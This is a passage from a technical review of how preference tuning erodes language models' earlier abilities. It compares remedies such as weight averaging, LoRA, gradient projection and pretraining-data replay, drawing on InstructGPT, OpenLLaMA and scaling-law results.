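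where $h_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves as weight $i$ changes. The method uses this sum as its penalty. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Training can then leave the first weight alone and use the second. The difficulty is that a developer has to estimate the curvature from data that represents the old abilities. For a language model, that means almost everything in its pretraining text.

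LoRA limits an update in another way, by restricting the number of directions in which a layer can change. It freezes the layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. Those weights can still be large, so LoRA does not limit how far the layer can move in each direction.

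Distillation penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities, in this case with a squared difference instead of a KL divergence. Like the KL penalty, it protects behaviour only on the prompts the developer uses to compute the penalty. Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The developer keeps a checkpoint from before the end of training, when the model has lost less capability but has also learned less from the tuning.

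### A comparison on one small model

Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open base model, to compare all these remedies except elastic weight consolidation. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used the result as their baseline. Their measurements therefore leave out anything the model lost in that fine-tuning.

For preference tuning, the researchers used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and a method called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each prompt. They measured translation from French, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and performance on four multiple-choice tests, including ARC and a test of everyday physical reasoning.

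As the reward rose, translation and reading scores fell steadily, while multiple-choice scores rose and then fell. An evaluation midway through training could therefore have shown a gain on multiple choice when the model was already getting worse at translation.

Lin and colleagues ran each remedy at several strengths and plotted the reward against the old abilities. Every remedy reduced the loss, but every one also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from weight averaging, which mixes the starting weights $\theta_0$ with the tuned weights $\theta$:

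$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

At a given reward, the averaged models kept more of their old abilities than models trained with almost any other remedy. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ on a finished model. In a separate comparison using PPO, averaging gave a much better trade-off between reward and retained abilities than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

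In the LoRA runs, the researchers needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward parts of each layer. A rank of 16 was enough when they also applied it to the attention parts, which combine information from different tokens. A developer who used a rank of 16 on the feed-forward parts alone might therefore see little forgetting only because the model had learned little about the preferences.

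The comparison may favour averaging somewhat. To test penalties such as L1 and L2, the researchers collected the best answers from an ordinary run and fine-tuned the starting model on them with the penalty applied. Many of these answers came from later versions of the model. Chen and colleagues have since found that training on a fixed set of answers can cause more forgetting than training on fresh ones, so a penalty applied during the original run might have done better.

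### Why averaging may work

A simplified example shows why a model partway between two checkpoints can be a good compromise. Suppose the old abilities are at their best at $\theta_0$, the preference reward is at its best at $\theta$, and each falls with the square of the distance from its best point. A model halfway between them ($\alpha=0.5$) then gets 75% of the improvement in reward with 25% of the damage. At $\alpha=0.8$, it gets 96% of the improvement with 64% of the damage, so going the rest of the way to $\theta$ adds only 4% of the improvement but 36% of the damage.

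However, an L2 penalty could lead to much the same point, so this doesn't explain why averaging did better. Lin and colleagues suggest that two models trained differently may rely on different features, such as an animal's shape or the texture of its fur when classifying a picture, and that an average of the two can use both sets.

Suppose each model uses $n$ features, $n_o$ of which are common to both. Each feature works with probability $1-p$ and adds random noise with a variance of 1. A single model has a signal of $(1-p)n$ and noise of $\sqrt n$, so the ratio is $(1-p)\sqrt n$. Adding the two models together doubles the signal. The $2(n-n_o)$ features that only one model uses still contribute a variance of 1 each, but the shared ones count twice and contribute 4 each. The total variance is $2(n+n_o)$, and the ratio becomes

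$$(1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt2\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}$$

If the models have no features in common, this is 41% higher than for one model. If they share half their features, it is 15% higher, and if they share all of them, there is no gain. The theory also predicts no gain if the two models perform unrelated tasks, because features for one task then don't help the averaged model with the other.

Lin and colleagues argue that translation and helpful conversation have most in common in a network's lower layers, where a better representation of words would help with both. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time, leaving the others as tuned. Averaging only the lowest group improved both the reward and the old abilities. They found the same for models tuned with DPO and PPO. This supports their explanation, although the mathematics describes a simple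 classifier, not a network that writes text.

### Different mixtures for different layers

The researchers then developed heterogeneous model averaging, a version that gives each of the three groups its own share of the tuned weights. The developer chooses the average share $\alpha$, and the method searches for the three shares that best preserve the reward while averaging to $\alpha$.

To find the three shares, the researchers have the tuned model write answers to the preference prompts and select about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest rewards. They then adjust the shares to make those answers as likely as possible. The method needs no examples of the old abilities, which is an advantage because a method tuned on one ability may neglect the rest. AdaMerging, an earlier method, did poorly on the multiple-choice tests when Lin and colleagues used it to choose a separate share for each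 of the 26 layers from labelled reading questions.

The new method consistently did better than ordinary averaging. Dividing the network into six or nine groups instead of three made the trade-off slightly worse, probably because having more shares to adjust can make the method fit the reward too closely.

Lin and colleagues also applied it to two public models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral 7B) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on Google's Gemma 7B). The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to one written by GPT-4.

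| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Multiple choice (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains are small. The win rate is based on 805 prompts, so even the larger of the two increases amounts to about ten answers. The table has no scores for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss the method recovered. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not remove the tax completely.

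They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they found reduced the loss without lowering the reward. By their formula, this mixture is one fifth tuned model and four fifths starting model. It would be surprising if so little of the tuned model kept the full reward, so they may have meant the reverse. Anyone using the method should test both mixtures.

### Later attempts at merging

Hugging Face used weight averaging to repair a loss in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters (*SmolLM3*, 2025). Preference tuning with APO, a variant of DPO, had improved mathematics, programming, conversation and several other abilities, but the model did worse on RULER, which tests whether a model can use information from very long texts. The developers averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then combined the result with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well, giving the tuned weights a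 share of 0.9 and the earlier ones 0.1. This restored the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Hugging Face traced most of that loss to a stage before preference tuning, in which the model trained on about 140 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The preference data may have added to the loss, since none of its examples were longer than 24,000 tokens. The result shows that a small share of an earlier checkpoint can be enough to bring back one ability, but not that the same mixture would restore others, such as translation.

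Thede and colleagues found no such favorable trade-off when they tested merging and LoRA on *CapTrack*'s wider range of abilities. They took three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, instruction-tuned on legal data, and merged each with its original version. They used TIES, which keeps only the largest changes to the weights, in this case the top tenth. Giving the tuned model a larger share in the merge improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Raising LoRA's rank had the same two effects, and so did raising its learning rate in a further test on Llama 3.1 8B.

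The merging method made little difference. On the same Llama model, ordinary averaging, TIES and two versions of DARE all produced a trade-off, though its shape varied. The result was similar after DPO. Merging the instruction-tuned model with the original before applying DPO worked best, recovering some of the legal performance while keeping part of the protection.

These findings conflict with those of Lin and colleagues less than they appear to, because the two groups asked different questions. Lin and colleagues compared remedies with each other and found that averaging gave up the least reward for a given amount of protection. Thede and colleagues asked whether any remedy could protect old abilities without giving up any gains, and found that none they tested could. A mixture that keeps three quarters of the gains and avoids three quarters of the damage is still a trade-off, but many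 developers would accept it. The remaining disagreement is over whether averaging can improve reward and old abilities at once, as it seemed to in OpenLLaMA's lower layers. Thede and colleagues did not report a test of averaging by layer.

Merging can also make a model much worse. Harmon and colleagues merged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they came from. For Qwen2.5-Coder and the reasoning model OpenThinker3, even a small share of the earlier weights lowered performance. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases and never reached an answer. Only OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model, improved slightly.

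The researchers suspect that training moved these weights too far from their starting point. Averaging works when models along the line between two checkpoints perform well, which they may not do when the checkpoints are far apart. The researchers also point out that successful merges in other studies often combined eight or more models. None of their three cases involved preference tuning on its own, which usually takes much less training than teaching a model to program or reason. Their failures are a reason to test every merged model, but they provide little evidence of how often merging fails after a short DPO run.

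Averaging may restore calibration more easily than other abilities, which would help explain why Hu and colleagues succeeded with calibration in 2025. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 70% and the tuned model gives it 99%. If the two sets of weights are close enough, the averaged model's log odds will be roughly halfway between, or a probability of about 94%. The model gives the same answer with less confidence, and a larger share of the base model would lower that confidence further. Recovering a forgotten translation is harder because the averaged model has to rank a different answer first.

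### Removing the harmful part of each update

Thede and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting probably requires methods that target particular abilities, since merging and LoRA limit useful and harmful changes alike. Several recent methods attempt this by projection, using examples of the old abilities to find the directions in which a change would affect those abilities and removing those directions from each training step.

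*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method called OGPSA, for orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment. The developer collects several small datasets, each representing an ability such as reasoning, programming or truthfulness. Let $L_i$ be the model's loss on dataset $i$ and $g_i$ its gradient. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights,

$$L_i(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_i(\theta)+g_i\cdot\Delta$$

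so the loss stays about the same if the change is perpendicular to $g_i$. OGPSA makes each safety update perpendicular to all the reference gradients at once.

It first converts those gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1. The first direction is $u_1=g_1/|g_1|$. For each later gradient, the method subtracts the part that lies along the directions it already has:

$$v_k=g_k-\sum_{j<k}(g_k\cdot u_j)\,u_j,\qquad u_k=\frac{v_k}{|v_k|}$$

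If $v_k$ is very short, the gradient adds almost nothing new, and the method discards it. The safety gradient $g_s$ then loses its component along every remaining direction:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\sum_k(g_s\cdot u_k)\,u_k$$

Suppose the reference gradients are $g_1=(1,0,0)$ and $g_2=(1,1,0)$. Converting them to perpendicular directions gives $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Subtracting the parts of a safety gradient $(2,-1,2)$ along these directions leaves $(0,0,2)$, which is perpendicular to both $g_1$ and $g_2$. The gradient's length falls from 3 to 2, so the model takes a smaller step toward safety. Without the conversion, subtracting the parts along $g_1$ and $g_2$ separately would leave $(-0.5,-1.5,2)$, which is not perpendicular to either reference gradient.

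The directions that matter change as the model trains, so OGPSA recalculates them at regular intervals from new batches of reference data. It can use the gradient of either supervised fine-tuning or DPO as the safety gradient. For a very small step, the resulting update reduces the safety loss as fast as possible without changing the reference losses.

The researchers applied SFT and then DPO to two models that already followed instructions. OGPSA raised the average gain over the starting model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But this average appears to combine four safety tests with six tests of general ability, including MMLU, GPQA and IFEval, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax the method removed.

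Like the correction in *SAVeR²*, OGPSA protects only the skills in its reference data, and only for small steps. Tiny errors could add up over a long training run, and a handful of gradients can block only a few of the billions of possible directions. The formula also assumes that training follows the projected gradient exactly, but an optimizer such as Adam rescales the step for each weight. For example, $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to $(1,1)$, but doubling its first number gives $(2,-1)$, which isn't.

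Projection can also discard useful changes. If a safety update would improve the model's reasoning, OGPSA removes that improvement, because it always makes the update perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. *SAVeR²* avoids this by correcting the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

A second method applies the same idea to the signals inside the network. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run general text through the starting model and record the inputs to each layer. If $K$ is a matrix with these inputs as its columns and $W$ holds the layer's weights, the layer's outputs are $WK$. For a change $\Delta$ in the weights, they become

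$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K$$

so they stay the same if $\Delta K=0$. The method projects every update onto changes that meet this condition. If the recorded inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, for example, an update may change only the weights that act on the third number. When the condition holds exactly, it protects the outputs for the recorded inputs whatever the size of the step, whereas OGPSA's guarantee is only for small ones.

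In practice, inputs from a large sample of text usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so protecting every direction in which they vary would prevent learning. Niu and colleagues therefore allow changes in directions where the inputs vary very little. This makes the protection approximate, and a rare skill might depend on those directions.

They also drop the KL penalty, because it pulls the model back toward a less safe reference model. Their constraint applies to general text instead of safety prompts, so it can leave the model free to change its answers to harmful requests while protecting its answers to other questions. They report better results than existing methods on seven safety tests, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability in areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction following. The method used only 40% of the examples in a public safety dataset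 and did not need to mix general examples into the training itself.

A developer can also use projection to protect preferences that a model learned earlier. *OrthAlign* (2025) restricts each new round of preference tuning to directions perpendicular to those that mattered for previous rounds so that, for example, training for harmlessness interferes less with helpfulness. This could help a developer who runs DPO several times, but it protects only the earlier preferences. A model could keep all of them and still get worse at reading or translation.

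## Can replaying earlier training data prevent the loss?

Replay mixes some of a model's earlier training data into its later training. In InstructGPT, it restored most of the reading and translation performance that the largest model had lost through RLHF. A much stronger KL penalty failed to do the same in a smaller model. But replay doubled the training time and made the smallest model less truthful, and in a later comparison it did worse than weight averaging on two of three kinds of test. It also requires the original data, which most people who tune an open model don't have.

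### How replay works

Forgetting is most severe when a network learns tasks one after another. Replay avoids this by training on old and new examples together. Suppose a single-layer network has the weights (1, 0), which give the correct output of 1 for an old input (1, 0). A new task requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 1). Training on the new example alone moves both weights equally, to (2, 1). The new output is right, but the output for the old input has risen to 2. Training on both examples leads to (1, 2), which fits both. If the two tasks required different outputs for the same input, no weights would satisfy both, and replay could only produce a compromise.

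Lin and colleagues describe two versions of replay from earlier research on continual learning, in which one model learns a series of tasks. One stores a few real examples from the old tasks, and the other uses a generative model to imitate them. In that research, the old and new datasets were usually about the same size, so replaying a tenth of the old data took little extra computation. A language model's pretraining text can be thousands of times larger than its preference data, so a developer can replay only a tiny part of it.

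### Replay in InstructGPT

OpenAI's version is called PPO-ptx. It adds one term to the RLHF objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. In the second part, $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, and the objective rises when the model gives that passage a higher probability. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of this term. Training went as follows:

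1. The model writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program splits the batch into eight groups of 64.
2. For one group, it computes the PPO gradient, which makes high-scoring answers more likely.
3. It computes a second gradient, for ordinary next-token prediction, on random pretraining passages. There are eight passages for every answer, or about 512 for the group.
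4. It multiplies the second gradient by 27.8, adds it to the first and updates the weights.

The full run used 256,000 answers and therefore about 2 million passages. If every passage filled the model's window of some 2,000 tokens, they would total about 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the roughly 300 billion that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues chose the coefficient by trying a range of values on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Values of 20 or more removed the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two reading tests they used. Higher values also lowered the reward on held-out prompts, though human ratings hardly changed. They used 27.8 for all three model sizes. Rewards and log-probabilities are on different scales, so this value doesn't mean that replay counted 27.8 times as much as the reward.

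Replaying eight passages per answer was a compromise between quality and training time. With four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. Using 32 seemed to improve human ratings in early tests, but training took several times as long. Eight doubled the training time compared with no replay.

### What it restored

These results are for the 175-billion-parameter model, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The last column shows the points PPO-ptx regained as a percentage of the points PPO lost, so a value above 100% means PPO-ptx beat GPT-3.

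| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP | Yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| French to English | Yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| SQuADv2 | No | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP | No | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
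| French to English | No | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

With examples in the prompt, replay removed all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, replay recovered less, and it recovered almost none of the loss on DROP. Most of that DROP loss was already present in the SFT model, before any reinforcement learning.

The table shows only the effect of replay during reinforcement learning, because both versions started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning already included 10% pretraining text. OpenAI also tried 0% and 50% during supervised fine-tuning, and the percentage made little difference to how people rated the final models.

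Replay did not help the smaller models on SQuADv2 when the prompt contained no examples. The 6-billion-parameter model's score fell from 58.7 to 47.4 after PPO and was 47.2 with replay. With examples in the prompt, its score fell from 62.3 to 52.3 after PPO, and replay raised it to 63.8. One possible reason is that a prompt with several solved examples resembles a document with a repeating pattern, which is common in pretraining text, while a bare instruction looks more like the prompts in the preference data. If so, replay would protect the model mainly on prompts with examples. Most users don't write prompts that way, so a developer who tested only with examples would wrongly conclude that replay had solved the problem.

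Replay can bring back a base model's faults as well as its abilities. On TruthfulQA, with six solved examples in the prompt, the share of true answers changed like this:

| Model size | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 31% | 55% | 30% |
| 6 billion | 22% | 59% | 48% |
| 175 billion | 28% | 76% | 71% |

Replay eliminated the smallest model's gain in truthfulness, but the largest model kept most of its gain. Web text is full of the misconceptions that the test covers, so training on it again probably made the smallest model more likely to repeat them.

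Replay also slowed forgetting but did not fully stop it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long as usual, with three random seeds. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 at first, but slightly lower on both by the end.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that the pretraining data itself was essential for keeping the old abilities. Unlike the KL penalty, replay trains the model on a broad sample of text, including some that requires skills OpenAI's customers rarely asked for.

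### A weaker result on a smaller model

Lin and colleagues later compared replay with weight averaging in OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data is public. They did the preference tuning on about 400 million tokens of answers that a reward model had rated highly. For replay, they added random pretraining text, from a quarter to four times that amount. Replay gave a better trade-off than averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common-sense questions and translation.

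They suggest that replay did worse because the sample was such a small part of the pretraining data that it may have contained too little text for some abilities. They put the share at about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. Their own token counts give a higher figure, since 1.6 billion replayed tokens out of 1.2 trillion is 0.13%. (The preference data alone would equal 0.03%, so they may have divided the wrong number.)

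Low coverage isn't a sufficient explanation at any of these values, because a random sample contains each kind of text in roughly the same proportion as the whole. If one pretraining token in 10,000 came from translations between French and English, a sample of 1.6 billion would include about 160,000 of them. Doubling the corpus without changing its composition would halve the coverage, but a sample of the same size would still include about 160,000. The relevant question is whether that is enough to maintain the skill, and the experiment didn't test this.

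The replay may also have been too weak. InstructGPT used eight pretraining passages for each answer and then scaled up their gradient, while Lin and colleagues used at most four times as much old text as new, without scaling up its gradient. At a ratio of four, OpenAI had often seen its models get worse at predicting pretraining text. The comparison is rough because one study counted passages and the other counted tokens, but stronger replay might have narrowed the gap between replay and averaging.

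Trying other amounts of replay would also have taken more compute, because each one requires training again, while averaging works on a finished model. For a small team, that is a good reason to try averaging first, even if the best possible replay would do slightly better. A developer could also use both, but Lin and colleagues compared them only as alternatives.

### How much old text is enough?

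Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that including 1% pretraining text in the fine-tuning mix prevents most forgetting. They studied ordinary fine-tuning on text, not preference tuning. They trained five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text and then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, court documents and program code. The amount of new text ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and the share of pretraining text in the mix ranged from zero to 5%.

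They measured forgetting by the pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text of the kind it first learned from. After fine-tuning, this loss closely followed

$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{b}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{a}}+E$$

where $D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the replayed share. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $a$ and $b$ separately for each kind of text. More new text increases forgetting, and more parameters reduce it. Replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model. For program code, $B$ is 1,512, so with 1% replay a model forgets as little as one with 16 times as many parameters would without it.

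The fitted constants also show how much of the middle term, the part that replay can affect, disappears at each level:

| New text | 0.1% replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Program code | 43% | 82% | 93% |
| Scientific papers | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| Wikipedia | 13% | 51% | 76% |

A 1% share of old text is a useful rule of thumb, but it doesn't remove forgetting completely. Replay helps most when the new text is very unlike the old, as mathematics problems are. It made less difference for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text. The constant $E$, about 0.05 for every kind of text, remains even if all the training text is old. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit of that low rate.

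Replay hardly affected how well the models learned the new text. When there was little of it, replay sometimes helped by reducing overfitting.

Replay required very little old text. In one run, the best checkpoint had seen only about 600,000 replayed tokens, roughly 0.01% or less of that model's pretraining data. This is further evidence that low coverage alone can't explain Lin and colleagues' result. But variety still mattered. When Bethune and colleagues repeated a limited stock of old text, long runs overfitted to it and forgetting increased.

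Damage to a rare skill could easily go unnoticed in the pretraining loss, because that loss averages over all kinds of text. If French made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and the loss on French rose by one nat, the average would rise by only 0.001 nats. A model could therefore look almost unchanged on this measure and still translate French much worse.

For this and other reasons, 1% replay is not a safe setting for RLHF. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, eight of every nine training examples were old text, and some losses still remained. Bethune and colleagues also stopped each run at its best score on the new text, which usually came early when there was little new text. Preference tuning has a different objective and may continue long after old abilities have started to decline. A scaling law for replay in preference tuning would need separate experiments that measure translation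 and reading scores as well as the pretraining loss.

### When the original data is unavailable

A developer without the pretraining data can have the model write a substitute before tuning begins. Let $p_0$ be the model at that point and $p_\theta$ the model in training. Training on text sampled from $p_0$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_0}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]=-H(p_0)-\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_0\,\|\,p_\theta\big]$$

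The entropy $H(p_0)$ measures how varied the old model's text is. It doesn't depend on the new weights, so this kind of replay amounts to a KL penalty. Like SuperHF's penalty, this penalty averages over text from the old model. It applies to any text that model generates, while the usual RLHF penalty applies only to answers to preference prompts.

The method can preserve only what the chosen model can still do. Text from an SFT model won't restore abilities that the model lost during SFT, so text from the base model may be the better choice. The text will also reproduce the mistakes of whichever model generated it. Rare skills are also hard to preserve. If the model writes French in one of every 1,000 passages, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten French passages. The developer can ask for more French, but only after realizing that French is at risk.

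The supervised safety training in *ThinkSafe* comes close to this method, since the models trained partly on their own answers to harmless prompts. They lost little reasoning accuracy, but training on refusals they wrote themselves probably also helped, so the result doesn't show how much the harmless answers contributed.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own on-policy answers, but this wasn't replay because the answers were all for the new task and gave the model no practice at its old ones. Replay and on-policy training could be combined. Another option that needs no old data is to leave out the riskiest preference pairs, as in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*.

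### General data in the preference stage

Recent open recipes tend to rely on a broad set of preference pairs in this stage. Olmo 3's preference data, for example, included prompts from a multilingual collection, and 60% of the pairs in *CapTrack*'s DPO runs were general rather than legal or medical. Such pairs fit DPO's loss as it is, but plain pretraining text doesn't, because a passage from the web has no rejected alternative. A developer who wants to replay that text has to add a separate prediction term, as OpenAI did with PPO.

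Thede and colleagues tested whether general data reduces forgetting in models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and got mixed results. In one experiment, they replaced their legal training mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3. The models forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning, and became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. But they handled reworded questions better, followed a required output format more reliably and lost less of the relevant information in their answers.

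The two mixtures differed less than it may seem, because the legal mixture already contained general data. For DPO, the experiment compared pairs that were all general with pairs that were 60% general. In a cleaner second experiment, Thede and colleagues removed the general data from the legal mixture and kept the amount of training the same. The effect of including general data again depended on the model and the ability. It reduced some losses and increased others, particularly in default behaviour and in following instructions and formats.

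They call this general data "replay", but it probably isn't the data the developers originally used to tune the models. Many of its answers come from other models, and imitating another model's answers can itself cause forgetting. The experiments therefore suggest that not every general dataset will protect old abilities, but they provide little evidence about replaying a model's own pretraining text.

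The proportions of the training data may matter as much as whether it includes general data. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe further training of Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, for work in law, tax and journalism. They set the proportions of their post-training data with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. The model's average score over all the tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5, and its multilingual score rose from 77.6 to 78.4.

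The developers report that they almost eliminated forgetting, but the programming score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and the factuality score from 76.2 to 73.7. These figures combine the effects of every training stage, so they can't show how much the choice of mixture protected the model or whether the preference stage caused any of the losses.
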